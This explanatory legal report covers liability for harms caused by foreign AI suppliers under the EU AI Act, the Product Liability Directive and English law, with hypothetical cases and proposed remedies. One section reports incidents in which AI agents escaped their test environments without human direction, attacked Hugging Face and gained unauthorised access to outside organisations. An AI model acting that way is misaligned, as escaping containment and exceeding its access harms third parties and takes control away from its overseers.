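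The UAE would find it hard to deny a relationship with G42, but it could still deny involvement in a particular decision. Its national security adviser also chairs the company, so a claimant would have to show which role he was acting in, perhaps from a single conversation. Washington can withhold chips if G42 misuses them, which gives it leverage that it lacks over Chinese exporters. Because it can also ask about G42's foreign customers, it could not easily claim that it had no influence.

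### Are American and Chinese suppliers equivalent?

Chinese officials and some European critics argue that American companies are no more independent than Chinese ones, since both must obey their governments' demands for data. They are largely right about the legal duty, but a company's chances of resisting depend on whether a court can refuse the order, whether the company may publish it, and whether companies have refused before.

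American companies have the advantage on all three. Anthropic published its refusal the day before the deadline and sued the Pentagon. It won in one court, where Judge Lin held that the Constitution protected its criticism, but lost in another, which deferred to the Pentagon on security. Microsoft fought the Dublin warrant, and Apple fought the FBI over a locked phone. No Chinese AI company is publicly known to have refused a security order, and China's intelligence law would require any company that did to keep the matter secret.

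However, these protections belong mainly to the company. Microsoft won its case about Dublin, but Congress then changed the law. American surveillance law protects foreigners abroad much less than Americans, so a judge's approval may do little for a European customer. The supplier's right to sue does not extend to a foreign victim, whose claim may be blocked by the defences open to American government contractors. The difference between the two countries matters to someone choosing a supplier, but it may be small for someone already harmed.

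Secrecy weakens the comparison further. In 2007 Yahoo refused to carry out warrantless surveillance for the US government and challenged the demand before the secret intelligence court. It lost, and it complied in 2008 after the government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day. Yahoo could not tell its users about any of this. A list of public refusals therefore leaves out secret refusals that failed and every case where a company obeyed. Carniaux's assurance that no transfer had happened has the same weakness, because a company under a secrecy order could not say otherwise.

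The reply is strong against anyone who treats Apple or Anthropic as typical, but the American and Chinese systems still differ. Yahoo could go to court, even if that court met in secret, and in 2014 the US government released about 1,500 pages from the case. Outsiders know about i-Soon's hacking for Chinese security agencies only through a leak and American prosecutors.

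## Who can be made to pay where the harm happens

A host country can avoid most arguments about who controls an AI company if it can hold someone on its own territory responsible. A judge can decide whether an importer sold a defective product, or whether a hospital used one carelessly, without knowing what the developer's home government ordered. The European Union relies heavily on this approach. Its regulators can fine developers under the AI Act, and from 9 December 2026 a new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for injuries caused by software.

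### The AI Act's reach

Part of the EU's 2024 AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks. Before a company from outside the EU puts such a model on the European market, it must appoint an authorised representative in the EU by written mandate (Better Regulation, *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024). The representative keeps the company's technical documents and answers the regulator's questions. DeepSeek told the Italian regulator that it did not operate in Italy, a claim that would be harder to defend for a company with a representative in Milan.

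The requirement has gaps. A company that publishes its model's weights under an open-source licence needs no representative unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. A representative must also resign, and tell the regulator why, if it has reason to think the company is breaking the Act, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. The regulator then loses its local contact when it may need one.

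The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office can demand information, test models and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation is enough for a fine.

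Lawyers disagree about whether the office can remove a model from the market. Barry Scannell, an Irish technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that it can do no more than impose fines. Article 93 of the Act does let the Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a company that ignores the request risks a fine. The result may depend on whether the company would rather pay than leave the market. Scannell adds that withdrawing a model might achieve little if people could still find it online.

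The Act does not apply to AI systems that companies sell, or agencies use, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It does apply to AI used in ordinary police work, and treats many police uses as high-risk. But a government could try to exempt a surveillance system by giving it to an intelligence agency, provided the police did not use it too.

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July, postponed them. They will now apply to stand-alone systems, including those for law enforcement, from 2 December 2027 and to AI embedded in other products from 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) and Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry.

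Anyone can report a suspected breach of the EU AI Act through the AI Office's complaint tool, but the Act gives injured people no right to damages, and fines go to public budgets. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025.

### Agents that left their test environments

The first serious test of the AI Office's powers concerns models that caused harm before their developers had sold them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left a closed test environment without human direction and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

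*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for more. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

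The Act may not have applied to the companies when these incidents happened. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both incidents because the models were still in testing.

The first of three replies to this argument is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's servers has reached the real world. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" there. But the Act defines real-world testing as something a developer sets up to gather data, and an agent's escape fits that definition poorly.

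The Commission has suggested that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that deciding the question case by case does not give companies legal certainty. He thinks the EU would have to change the law if the exemption does cover such incidents.

The most promising reply relies on the companies' existing duties. Under Article 55, a company that offers a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks that may come from the model's development as well as its use. Both companies already sell such models in Europe. Bloomberg's sources similarly said the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research. The companies could answer that the duty applies to each model separately and does not yet cover an unreleased one.

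*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California, where OpenAI is based, sued the company on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Neither California nor the Commission has to show that any government directed the attacks.

### What the Product Liability Directive covers

An injured person can claim compensation under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A correction published in May 2026 settled that date. The previous directive still covers older products. Each member state must write the new rules into its own law, and Germany's parliament passed its version in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

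The directive counts software as a product. The German bill implementing it also covered AI systems and cloud software, according to BVMed (2026), the German medical technology association. A claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but does not have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and judges must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after release. A maker that still controls the software through updates also remains liable for defects an update introduces.

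If the maker is outside the EU, the claimant can sue the maker, the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU. If there is no importer or representative, the company that stores and ships the product is liable. If the claimant cannot identify any of these companies, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month. An online marketplace can sometimes be liable on the same terms. According to EUbusiness, the aim is that a victim always has someone in the EU to claim from.

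That aim may fail for software. The directive defines a shipping company as one that provides at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching. An online subscription needs none of these. If a European customer subscribes directly to a foreign AI service, there may also be no importer, which leaves only the authorised representative.

The directive defines a representative as anyone in the EU with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for the maker. This wording could cover a representative appointed under the AI Act, who would then have to answer to victims as well as regulators. No court has yet decided whether it does. If courts rule that it does, representatives will probably insist that developers insure them, because a small firm that keeps another company's documents could hardly pay compensation for a serious injury.

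Only some kinds of damage count:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for professional purposes
- the loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally

The list does not include wrongful arrest, discrimination or loss of privacy. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so Hugging Face could not use it against OpenAI. National law can fill some of these gaps. In Germany, a claimant can still sue over violations of personal rights under section 823 of the Civil Code, according to the law firm Reed Smith, but generally has to prove fault.

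The rules on evidence may matter most for AI. Once a claimant makes a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

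The directive exempts a maker from liability if the defect results from complying with "legal requirements", but does not specify which country's. A company could try to argue that a law or order in its home state had required the harmful feature. European judges may well refuse to accept a foreign government's requirements as an excuse for an unsafe product, and the company would lose its appearance of independence from that government by making the argument.

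### Due diligence and English law

The EU's due diligence directive of 2024 requires large companies to look for human rights abuses in their operations and business relationships. Amendments agreed in December 2025 made it much narrower, so it now covers only EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in annual turnover, and foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU. They have to comply from July 2029. The amendments also removed the EU-wide rule under which victims could have sued a company for breaching these duties, so whether they can sue depends on each country's law.

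Microsoft and Google are large enough to fall under the directive, but many surveillance companies are not. Beyond the sale, the directive's duties cover only some distribution, transport and storage on the company's behalf, not what the customer does with the product. If the product is under export controls, the duties no longer cover its distribution once a government has authorised the export. The home state's licence therefore reduces what the company has to check for the most sensitive technology.

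Britain has not passed a special law on liability for AI. On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on AI harms, according to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2026). The taskforce concluded that existing English law can largely deal with such harms (SCL, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, 2026). The statement is not binding, but Mills & Reeve expects it to influence judges (*UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026).

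Developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for later harms they could not have foreseen, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. But Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* explains that developers are more likely to be liable the more their systems can do without human input. These principles favour a company whose customer finds an unexpected use for a general tool more than one that keeps serving a police force after newspapers have reported abuses. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce also makes clear that its statement covers only non-deliberate harms, so the statement offers little guidance on a customer that abuses people on purpose.

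### A patient in Germany

Suppose a company outside the EU sells German hospitals an AI tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The tool enters the European market in January 2027. In March it ranks a woman having a heart attack as non-urgent, and the delay leaves her permanently disabled.

| Defendant | Her claim | Main obstacle | Could she enforce a judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Product liability | Proving the defect, and that faster treatment would have helped | Yes, against assets in the EU; elsewhere it depends on local courts |
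| Local subsidiary | Product liability, if it is the importer or representative | A subsidiary that only does marketing may be neither | Yes, up to the value of its assets |
| Importer | Product liability | The same proof as against the developer | Yes, unless it is insolvent |
| Hospital | Negligent treatment | Showing that staff should have overruled the tool | Yes, and it is probably insured |
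| Home state | Compensation for an order that caused the defect | Immunity, and proof of the order | Very unlikely |

She would probably sue the importer and the hospital first. Where several companies in the supply chain are liable under the directive, she can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost. If the tool was defective, the importer cannot reduce its liability by arguing that a nurse also made a mistake. The hospital's liability is less clear, because staff cannot recheck every ranking when the tool is meant to save them time. They would be easier to blame if the patient had told them about chest pain and they had followed the tool's ranking anyway.

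EU medical device law also helps her. A foreign maker must already have an authorised representative in the EU, who shares its liability for a defective device if the maker has neglected its duties under that law. The maker must also have enough financial cover for potential claims. A breach of a safety rule can create a presumption that the product was defective, but the AI Act's high-risk rules will not yet apply to triage tools in March 2027, so to use that presumption she would have to find a breach of the medical device rules.

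If the developer refuses to hand over the model's logs, the court can presume that the tool was defective. She would still need medical evidence that the delay caused her disability, because not everyone recovers from a heart attack after prompt treatment. The outcome would be less certain if the hospital had bought the tool in 2025, because the old law would apply, and lawyers long disagreed about whether it covered software supplied over the internet. A major update after 8 December 2026 might count as a new product, but she would have to argue the point.

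If the importer went bankrupt, she might need to collect from the developer abroad. Courts elsewhere in the EU would enforce a German judgment almost automatically. American states usually enforce foreign money judgments if the foreign court had jurisdiction and treated the defendant fairly. Chinese courts look for a treaty or reciprocity, and can refuse enforcement on grounds of sovereignty, security or the public interest.

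The home state would matter only if its officials had caused the defect, for example by ordering a secret change to the software. States are generally immune from suit in foreign courts over sovereign acts, as opposed to commercial ones. Some countries make an exception for injuries on their own territory, but even there a winning claimant usually cannot seize embassies, military equipment or central bank reserves. She has better defendants to sue, and she does not need to settle who controls the company.

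### A journalist outside the EU

The same company sells a surveillance tool to the police in a country outside the EU. The tool compares anonymous articles with social media posts and correctly identifies the journalist who wrote them. A court then jails her for three years for insulting the president.

| Defendant | Her claim | Main obstacle | Could she enforce a judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Negligence or complicity, in its home courts | The police chose the target, and home law may bar the claim | Yes, if the home courts rule for her |
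| Local subsidiary | Complicity or breach of privacy, in local courts | The same court system jailed her | Only with the local courts' help, and it may own little |
| Importer | The same | It delivered what the police had lawfully ordered | Only with the local courts' help |
| Police | Wrongful imprisonment | No independent court at home, and immunity abroad | Only if the government decides to pay |
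| Home state | Complicity, through an export licence or an order | Immunity, and proof of what officials knew or ordered | Almost never |

The EU's product liability rules would not help her, because the company never put this tool on the European market and imprisonment is not a type of damage they cover. The AI Act would not apply either, since the tool was neither sold nor used in the EU. Even a product liability law like the EU's in her own country would fit her case badly, because the tool was not defective and identified the right person. Safety rules that aim to make AI more accurate do not protect people from police who use accurate AI to punish them for journalism.

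Her best chance against the developer is probably in its home country, where it keeps its assets. If the developer is American, she would have to rely on state law, because the US Supreme Court has closed the Alien Tort Statute to modern human rights claims. In England, the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019) allowed Zambian villagers to proceed with a pollution claim against the parent company of a local mine. But a supplier has less control over a foreign police force than a parent company has over its subsidiary. She would have a stronger case if the developer's engineers had helped the police search for her.

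Criminal prosecutors can sometimes do more than a private claimant, because they can search offices and seize contracts. In 2021, French judges charged executives of Amesys with complicity in torture. Amesys, a French company, had sold surveillance technology to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya. Such cases require prosecutors or judges willing to pursue a company from their own country, and the company or its managers must be within their reach.

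Data protection law might let her claim compensation in Europe. The EU's data protection regulation could apply, even though she is not European, if the developer stored or analysed her data through a company established in the EU. Microsoft's storage of Palestinian phone calls in the Netherlands suggests that a developer could do this. The regulation allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss. But a cloud provider that only processes data for a customer is liable mainly for breaking its own duties or ignoring the customer's lawful instructions. If the police ran the tool on their own computers, she would not have even this claim.

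The police who arrested the journalist are the most obvious culprit, but a foreign court would normally treat the arrest as a sovereign act. Ghanem al-Masarir won his case against Saudi Arabia over Pegasus because he lived in Britain when the spying happened, but the journalist was in her own country. If that country accepts the jurisdiction of a regional human rights court, she could sue there, but the court could not force the government to pay. The 2019 Hague convention on enforcing judgments abroad would not help much, because it excludes privacy cases and law enforcement activities.

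She could also challenge the home state's decision to license the export, if that country's courts allow it. In 2019 the English Court of Appeal ruled that ministers had acted unlawfully by licensing arms sales to Saudi Arabia without properly assessing whether Saudi forces had broken the laws of war. Such a ruling can make a government reconsider its licences, but it does not compensate anyone. An international claim against the home state would need proof of complicity or control, and another government willing to bring it.

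### Proposed remedies

Victims like the journalist most need a court that will hear their case, a defendant with money, and information about the sale. Some remedies would provide the information and the defendant, but few would provide the court.

**Disclosure of state ownership and orders** would help buyers before a sale. The EU already requires bidders for its largest public contracts to report financial support from foreign governments. Host countries could extend this to smaller AI contracts and ask about board rights as well as shares, since a shareholder with 1 percent of ByteDance had the right to appoint a director. Companies object that ownership reveals little about control, which is true and is a reason to ask about more than ownership. They also object that the information will be used to exclude them regardless of what it shows.

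Orders are harder to disclose, because secrecy laws in China and the United States can forbid it. Under a disclosure rule, a company might therefore say only that it has nothing it may lawfully report. A buyer could instead ask whether the law allows the company to disclose an order and whether the company can challenge one in court. The company can answer both questions truthfully without revealing any secret. Blycha and colleagues propose a public registry that links each AI agent to a legally responsible person or organisation. This would help a victim find a defendant, but it would not show who had instructed that defendant.

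**Published export licences** would give the journalist what she lacks most, the supplier's name and proof that officials had examined the buyer. The EU already publishes figures on licences for surveillance technology by type and destination, but these do not generally identify individual customers. Governments object that publication would warn criminals which tools the police use and expose commercial secrets to rivals. They could meet much of this objection by publishing only the supplier, destination, type of agency and stated purpose, after a delay and without technical details. To avoid embarrassment, a government might stop requiring licences. Services that run on the developer's own servers often need no licence, so a published list could leave out many of the most important deals.

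**Compulsory insurance or a bond** would give victims a source of compensation when the defendant has no local assets. Shipowners have to insure oil tankers against pollution, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. A host country could similarly require an AI supplier to hold insurance or deposit money before it sells a high-risk system. This would work well for the patient in Germany, whose main risk is that a liable company cannot pay.

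Insurers would have trouble setting premiums, because they have few past claims to study and one bad update could injure people in hundreds of hospitals at once. A large deposit would also favour the biggest companies. Blycha and colleagues warn that under strict liability without a way to manage and insure the risk, the scale of that risk could discourage companies from using AI agents at all. Limiting each insurer's payments, with a public fund covering the rest, would reduce this problem but shift part of the cost to taxpayers.

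Insurance fits the journalist's case badly. Insurers commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and the government that jailed her would decide whether to demand a bond and who could claim from it. The home state would instead have to make insurance a condition of the export licence and let foreign victims claim in its own courts. Its exporters would complain that competitors from other countries faced no such cost. They would probably be right, since even the Montreux Document on private military companies imposed no new obligations.

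**A presumption of state control** is the most ambitious of these ideas. If a home state or its company withheld records of their dealings, a court would presume that the state had controlled the company's conduct, and the state would have to prove otherwise. The Product Liability Directive already applies a similar presumption to product defects. But governments withhold security records for many reasons, so a refusal to disclose them may be weak evidence of control.

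Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20 percent chance that a state controlled the conduct, and that it would withhold its records 95 percent of the time if it did and 70 percent of the time if it did not. By Bayes' rule, a refusal raises the chance of control only to about 25 percent. If a judge could inspect the records in private, states that did not control the conduct might refuse only 20 percent of the time, and a refusal would then raise the chance of control to about 54 percent. Without a safe way to disclose, presuming control from a refusal would mostly punish states for secrecy.

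A presumption of state control would also need a change in the law. The International Court of Justice did not presume control when Serbia withheld documents in the Bosnian genocide case. In a national court, the state could still claim immunity.

A narrower presumption against the company would be easier to adopt. If a supplier withheld its contract, access logs and update history, a court could presume that it knew how the customer was using the product. The claimant would still have to prove the harm and a legal duty, but not the supplier's knowledge or its relationship with its government. A company could lose because its home state had forbidden it to produce the records. That seems unfair, but the victim is even less responsible for the secrecy, and exporters that kept losing such cases would have reason to press their government to relax it. The rule would help the journalist only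 if a court outside her own country agreed to hear the case.
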